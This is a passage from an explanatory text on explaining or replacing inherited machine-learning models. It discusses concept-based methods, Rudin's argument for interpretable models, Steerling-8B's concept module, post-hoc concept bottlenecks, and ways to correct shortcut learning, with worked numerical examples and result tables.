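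Researchers have also trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested such an explainer on models that had learned extra information through further training. The explainer could often recover this information, even though it was not in the prompt and the explainer had not been trained on activations from such models. This is good evidence that its answers came from the activations and not from its own knowledge. Any given answer may still be wrong, because a language model can produce a fluent guess when the activation contains nothing relevant.

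### Data, cost and the work of naming

The methods differ in what the analyst has to supply:

| Method | Data | Access | Main cost | Naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | About 50 images per class | Activations and gradients | Running 7,250 patches per class | A person names each cluster |
| CRAFT | Images the model assigns to the class | Activations, and running later layers on altered ones | About 0.5 seconds per class to fit | A person names each component |
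| LAD | Images of each class | As for CRAFT | About 15 seconds per class for the names and 0.03 to fit, plus CLIP runs | Automatic, from a fixed list |
| Text2Concept | Many unlabelled images | Activations | Training one linear layer | The analyst supplies phrases |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large set of activations | Activations | Training a second network | Thousands of features to name |
| ProDG | No images | Activations and gradients | 15,000 training steps | A person interprets the pictures |
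| CAuSE | Inputs with written explanations | Activations and the final layers' weights | Training about 450 million parameters | People write explanations in advance |

Akash and colleagues measured the fitting times for CRAFT and LAD on one graphics card. LAD also has to run CLIP on each image about 49 times, once for each position of the red circle, which could easily take longer than the fit.

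For an image classifier with a few classes of interest, CRAFT is a reasonable first choice because it needs few images and someone can look through 25 components per class in an afternoon. An analyst who suspects a shortcut should run it on the model's mistakes as well as its successes, then test anything surprising by editing the input. The images should be exactly as the model receives them in use, because clustering and factorisation can't find a hospital tag in the margin of an X-ray if someone has cropped the margin off.

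## Whether to explain an inherited model or replace it

An analyst who knows which concepts a model relies on must still decide whether anyone should use it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that for decisions such as bail, parole and diagnosis, people should use models they can read directly instead of explaining black boxes.

### Rudin's case

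If an explanation matched everything a model computes, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Rudin therefore concludes that any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and those people cannot tell that theirs is wrong.

An explanation can also match a model's predictions for the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores with race as an input, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a linear imitation could use race even if COMPAS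 does not. The imitation therefore can't settle whether COMPAS depends on race. She would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

Other explanations leave out too much. Rudin shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two saliency maps, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The two maps look almost the same, so a saliency map shows which part of the picture the network uses but not how.

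Complicated models also make human error more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of containing a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one. The score doesn't account for the seriousness of the current offence, so judges have to consider it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

Rudin thinks people mostly assume that black boxes are more accurate, which is the usual argument for them. She criticises a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain, because it is not based on data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable results made more difference, because they helped her team find errors in the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring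 company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well as the black boxes, and one won a prize.

Her most striking comparison is between COMPAS and a model that predicts an arrest within two years if any of these is true:

- the person is male and aged 18 to 20
- the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
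- the person has more than three prior offences

On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions. An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by minimising

$$\text{share of people misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. The resulting model treats young men differently from young women, which may be unfair, but anyone can see this and object.

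Most of this evidence comes from tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. For images, Rudin cites a network from her own group that compares parts of a photograph with typical parts from training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities. This network was about as accurate as the networks it was based on. She admits that interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build, and that a company would struggle to charge for a model made of three rules.

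### When the model has to stay

Some people who cannot change a model can still stop using it. A court system that licenses COMPAS cannot rewrite it but could drop it, while a defendant can do neither. Rudin's argument is mainly for people who choose or regulate models. She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

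A user with enough labelled cases can make that comparison without waiting for a law. If a hospital trains a short rule list on its own records and the list predicts readmissions as well as the product it bought, the hospital has a good reason to switch. If the list does much worse, the hospital knows how much accuracy it would lose by switching.

The argument that explanations must be wrong is strongest against surrogates, which are meant to stand in for the whole model. Many of the tests in earlier sections support much narrower claims. In the example with four skin photographs, adding a ruler raised the model's predicted probability of melanoma by 0.02 on average, which is true even though it leaves out nearly everything else about the model.

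One of Rudin's own examples supports explaining a model that stays in use. Researchers found that a network for reading X-rays was picking up the word "portable", which indicated the type of equipment. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have made the problem impossible to miss. That seems too optimistic, because participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study mostly failed to reject faulty classifiers even when shown explanations, unless they also had a warning and TCAV scores.

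Her points about typing errors and missing information apply fully to an inherited model. To act on them, users can have two people enter the data separately, find out which relevant facts the model never receives, and resubmit a case with one entry changed to see how much a mistake there would affect the output.

### Interpretability built into training

Madsen and colleagues go further than Rudin. In their 2026 paper, they argue that post-hoc methods are used to look for structure that training never created. Ordinary training rewards correct predictions, but it doesn't reward keeping concepts separate or responding sensibly when part of the input is missing. Their company, Guide Labs, has a commercial interest in the argument.

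They call an explanation faithful if it meets two conditions. **Agreement** means that the explanation predicts what happens when someone changes the input or an activation:

$$\lvert\Delta\ell-\hat{\Delta}\ell\rvert\le\xi$$

Here $\Delta\ell$ is the actual change in the logit, $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ is the change the explanation predicts, and $\xi$ is the largest acceptable error. If an explanation predicts that removing a word will lower the logit by 2, and the logit falls by 1.7, the error is 0.3. **Validity** means that training prepared the model for changes of that kind. Replacing a word with a symbol that never appeared in training fails this condition, even if the prediction is right.

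The user of an inherited model can check agreement by making the change and running the model. Validity is harder to check because it depends on how somebody else trained the model. The user can choose realistic changes but cannot train the model on them.

Steerling-8B, the company's language model with 8 billion parameters, is an attempt to meet both conditions. An automatic system labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts. During training, the model also had to fill in masked words, so it learned to treat a mask as missing information. Just before the output, a concept module splits the activation into three parts, which gives each word's logit as a sum:

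$$\text{logit}=w\cdot k+w\cdot u+w\cdot r$$

Here $k$ is the part from labelled concepts, $u$ is the part from concepts the model learned without labels, $r$ is whatever remains, and $w$ holds the output weights for the word. If the three terms are 2, 1.5 and 0.5, the logit is 4.

The sum is always exact because $r$ is defined as the remainder. It would be exact even if the concepts had the wrong names or the remainder made up nearly all of the logit. Madsen and colleagues recognise this and use extra training objectives to keep the labels accurate and the remainder small. But their measure of how much the concepts explain includes unlabelled concepts. In the example, it would be 3.5 out of 4, or 88%, although the labelled concepts account for only half of the logit.

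Steerling-8B attributes its output to input words using integrated gradients with the mask as the baseline. This method also has a weakness, because training covered both ends of the path from mask to word but not the blends in between. Madsen and colleagues nevertheless describe the path as made up of states the model was trained on. Replacing a word with the mask and measuring the change would better meet their validity condition.

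On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. The shortfall could come from the concept module or from less training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of interpretability. A better test compared models with and without the module at equal amounts of computing power, across a thousandfold range. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. This is good evidence that interpretability need not reduce performance more as models grow, at least up to the sizes tested.

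None of this makes an existing model easier to explain. Steerling-8B is a possible replacement, but only the two conditions are useful to a user who cannot switch to it.

### Several explanations or several models

Madsen and colleagues raise two further objections to post-hoc explanation that are easy to confuse. One is non-identifiability, which means that more than one explanation can fit the same model. Suppose a network computes its zebra logit as $a_1+a_2$, where $a_1$ responds to stripes and $a_2$ to manes. One analyst reports that the network adds evidence from stripes and manes. Another defines

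$$s=a_1+a_2,\qquad d=a_1-a_2$$

and reports that the network uses a single "zebra" feature, $s$, and ignores $d$. Both descriptions reproduce every activation and every logit. They also predict the same result for any edit, since raising $a_1$ by 1 raises $s$ by 1 and the logit by 1. No experiment on the network can choose between them.

Experiments can still rule out other explanations. If a third analyst says that only manes matter, raising $a_1$ will prove them wrong. Better data can also sometimes separate two explanations. If every photograph in the audit set that has a ruler also has a dark border, either the ruler or the border could explain the model's mistakes until the analyst finds or makes a photograph with only one of them.

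The other objection is that equally accurate models can work differently. One lender's model might rely on income and another's on postcode, with the same error rate. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. Madsen and colleagues count it against post-hoc explanation because a different training run could have produced a model with a different explanation. That matters to a scientist who wants to learn about lending in general, but much less to an applicant who wants to know about the model that rejected them.

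The main difficulty in explaining a given model is non-identifiability. The Rashomon effect matters when the model might change, because an explanation of last year's version may be wrong for this year's, even if the supplier reports the same accuracy.

It is also Rudin's reason for expecting good replacements to exist. She argues that if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is probably simple enough to read. She presents this as likely but not proven, and such a model may still be hard to find.

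### Replacing only the final classifier

Some methods keep most of an inherited network and replace the rest. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts, then uses only those concepts to make its prediction. Training one normally requires concept labels for the whole training set. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead build one from a finished network:

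1. Train a CAV for each concept. They used 50 pairs of images per concept, which need not come from the network's training data.
2. Measure how far each input's activation $f(x)$ extends along each CAV $c_i$:

$$f_C^{(i)}(x)=\frac{f(x)\cdot c_i}{\lVert c_i\rVert^2}$$

3. Train a new linear classifier on these measurements, with a penalty that keeps most of its weights at or near zero.

If an activation is (2, 1) and the CAVs for two concepts are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the measurements are 2 and 1.5. The new classifier takes only those two numbers as input, so its weights show how much each concept counts towards each class.

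If the concepts leave out something important, a hybrid version adds a second linear classifier that takes the whole activation as input and corrects the first classifier's errors.

| Task and measure | Original | Concepts only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species, accuracy | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000), AUROC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC), AUROC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |
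| 100 kinds of object, accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |

Only the birds and HAM10000 rows compare the new classifier with a finished model that somebody might inherit. In the other two rows, the "original" is a linear classifier that the researchers trained on the network's activations. With eight concepts, the new classifier nearly matched the original on HAM10000 but scored 0.085 lower on ISIC, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that eight concepts were enough to match the original on both skin datasets.

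These explanations describe a new predictor, which can have similar accuracy to the old one and still give different answers. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of cases. A patient diagnosed by the original model would learn little from the new one's weights unless someone had checked that both models gave that patient the same answer for the same reason.

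The hybrid is even harder to explain. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that its second classifier changes the prediction when the concepts give the wrong answer, so in those cases the concept weights explain a prediction that the hybrid did not make.

The concepts can also have misleading names, since they come from CAVs. Nicolson and colleagues found that CAVs for medical features of skin lesions were sometimes barely better than guessing on held-out images. A user should check each CAV before trusting a weight attached to its name.

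### Fine-tuning a model to respond to concepts

A doctor might want to correct a model's view of one patient instead of replacing its classifier. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), devised a way to do this without changing the weights. They train a probe $q$ to predict concepts from the activation $z$. When the doctor supplies corrected concept values $c'$, the method looks for a new activation $z'$ that solves

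$$\arg\min_{z'}\;\lambda\,\mathcal L_c\bigl(q(z'),c'\bigr)+d(z,z')$$

The first term penalises disagreement between the probe and the doctor, and the second keeps the new activation close to the original. The rest of the network then runs on $z'$. Laguna and colleagues call the network intervenable if correct concept values improve its predictions, and they measure this by how much the prediction error falls.

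The method worked on an easy set of animal photographs but not on chest X-rays, where the network had to detect whether a scan showed any abnormality. The concepts were mostly particular abnormalities taken from radiologists' reports, so their correct values should have nearly determined the answer, but supplying them did not help. The network may not rely much on those concepts, or the probe may have found directions that the later layers don't use.

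Laguna and colleagues fixed this by fine-tuning the layers after the edited one so that predictions improved when the concept values were correct. On the chest X-rays, the fine-tuned network also did better without any help from a doctor, with an AUROC of 0.808, compared with 0.789 for the original, 0.801 for a post-hoc bottleneck and 0.765 for a concept bottleneck trained from the start. On CIFAR-10, a set of everyday images, fine-tuning slightly lowered the AUROC from 0.879 to 0.873.

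Fine-tuning used labelled examples that the original network had not seen, so the extra data could explain some of the gain on X-rays. But two other kinds of fine-tuning on the same examples lowered the score to 0.785 and 0.773, so the extra data is unlikely to explain all of the gain.

Someone with only query access can use none of these methods, and someone who cannot change the weights cannot use the fine-tuned version. The options differ in what they leave of the original model:

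| Option | What changes | What an explanation then describes |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc explanation | Nothing | The inherited model |
| Editing activations | One run at a time | The inherited model's response to the edit |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | The final classifier | A new predictor built on the old features |
| Fine-tuning for interventions | The weights after the edited layer | A new model with the same early layers |
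| Full replacement | Everything | A different model |

### Measuring a fault and limiting its effects

If an analyst finds that a model relies on a shortcut, the user can restrict where the model runs, remove the shortcut from its inputs, send some cases to a person, correct the activations during each run, or stop using the model.

Whether to explain an inherited model or replace it depends on where the model fails, which overall accuracy can hide. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a classifier to find breast cancer in microscope images from two hospitals whose images had different colour casts. Nearly all the cancer images came from one hospital and nearly all the healthy ones from the other. The classifier was right on 99% of the validation images, which had the same imbalance. On a balanced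 test set, its accuracy was 55.3% overall and 9.2% in the worst of the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis.

Restricting that classifier to one hospital would not make it usable. It had mostly learned to tell the hospitals apart, so it would give nearly every patient at the same hospital the same answer. In another version of the data, one hospital supplied images of both healthy and cancerous tissue, while the other supplied almost only healthy ones. A classifier trained on that version might be usable at the first hospital, but the user should first measure its accuracy there on healthy and cancerous tissue separately.

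**Filtering inputs** suits shortcuts that are easy to separate from the rest of the image. A clinic can photograph a lesion again without the ruler, or crop a hospital tag out of an X-ray. But a colour cast covers the whole image, so removing it could also remove useful information. Any filtering may produce images that the model handles badly, so the user should test the model on filtered images with known diagnoses.

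Sending cases to a person requires a reliable way to pick them out. If 100 of 1,000 scans carry a misleading tag and a detector catches 90, doctors read those 90 and the model still handles the other 10. Delzer and Bender's results show how poor automatic detection can be. They used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups images by similarities in the model's heat maps. In one set of face photographs, ten unsmiling people had a bold watermark. SpRAy's group for these photographs contained 30 images, only six of which belonged there. For four of the nine versions of the data, they could not get usable groups. Records that already show which hospital or scanner an image came from are a safer basis for referral.

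### Correcting activations and retraining

A user with access to the model's internals can also correct its activations each time it runs, using the projection described earlier. Delzer and Bender tested a version called Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), which sets every input's value along the shortcut's CAV to the average for inputs without the shortcut.

Whether this works without retraining depends on what the network learned. Suppose a model diagnoses melanoma when

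$$a_1+2a_2>1.5$$

where $a_1$ measures irregularity and $a_2$ is 1 if there is a ruler. A benign lesion with $a_1=0.5$ and a ruler scores 2.5, so the model gets it wrong. Setting $a_2$ to 0 lowers the score to 0.5 and corrects the diagnosis. An irregular lesion with $a_1=2$ still scores 2, so the model still detects it.

Now suppose nearly every melanoma in training had a ruler and nearly every benign lesion had none, and the model learned to diagnose melanoma when

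$$0.1a_1+2a_2>1$$

With $a_2$ set to 0, even an irregular lesion with $a_1=2$ scores only 0.2, and the model classifies it as benign. The projection removed the shortcut, but the network had barely learned to use anything else. Projection alone, like restricting use, helps only if the model already works on inputs without the shortcut.

Delzer and Bender studied mostly cases like the second example and retrained the later layers after adding the projection. They compared P-ClArC with four other corrections on nine versions of five image datasets. In eight versions, the training set had only 800 images, with eight in each of the rarest combinations of class and shortcut. The table gives accuracy with the four combinations weighted equally, first averaged across all nine versions and then for the cancer images in which one hospital supplied both classes.

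| Correction | What it retrains | Mean of nine | Cancer images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 64.7% | 75.4% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Last layer, on a small balanced set | 68.8% | 81.8% |
| Group DRO | All layers, with more weight on groups that do badly | 71.3% | 81.0% |
| P-ClArC | Layers after the projection | 75.2% | 81.5% |
| RR-ClArC | The network, with a penalty on sensitivity to the shortcut's CAV | 78.9% | 75.1% |
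| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | Last layer, on additional generated images | 84.1% | 75.4% |

All five changed the weights, so the results do not show what projection achieves on its own. The results are more useful to a developer who has received a report of the fault.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation did best on six of the nine versions. It alters images until the model changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. The teacher would normally be a human expert, but here it was a model trained on balanced data. This gave the method information the others did not have, and a human expert might make more mistakes.

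Deep Feature Reweighting had the opposite problem. Its designers recommend using new examples, but Delzer and Bender reused training images to keep the comparison fair, 32 in most versions. The network had often already memorised these images, so it could learn little more from them.

The results on the cancer images show that relying on the average ranking is risky. The two methods with the best averages did not improve results there, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation lowered accuracy in the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%. P-ClArC was the only explanation-based method that improved the average on every version.

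Choosing the settings for a correction was also difficult. In most versions, the validation set had only two images for each of the rarest combinations, so a setting could look good by luck. On images of ovarian follicles, the version of P-ClArC the researchers selected scored 76.6%, while another they had trained would have scored 81.1%. A user who tries projection at fixed weights faces the same choice of layer and CAV, and should set aside enough examples of the rare cases to test it. The test should include inputs without the shortcut, because the projection alters those too.

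**Withdrawing the model** is the remaining option. It is right when the user cannot tell which cases the fault affects, or when the model does no better than a simpler alternative after the user has dealt with the fault. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from a proprietary model by the company BreezoMeter. According to Rudin, the model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when other models rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Nobody outside the company could find out why, but people could still stop relying on the model because the US Environmental Protection Agency already published a well-tested index for free.
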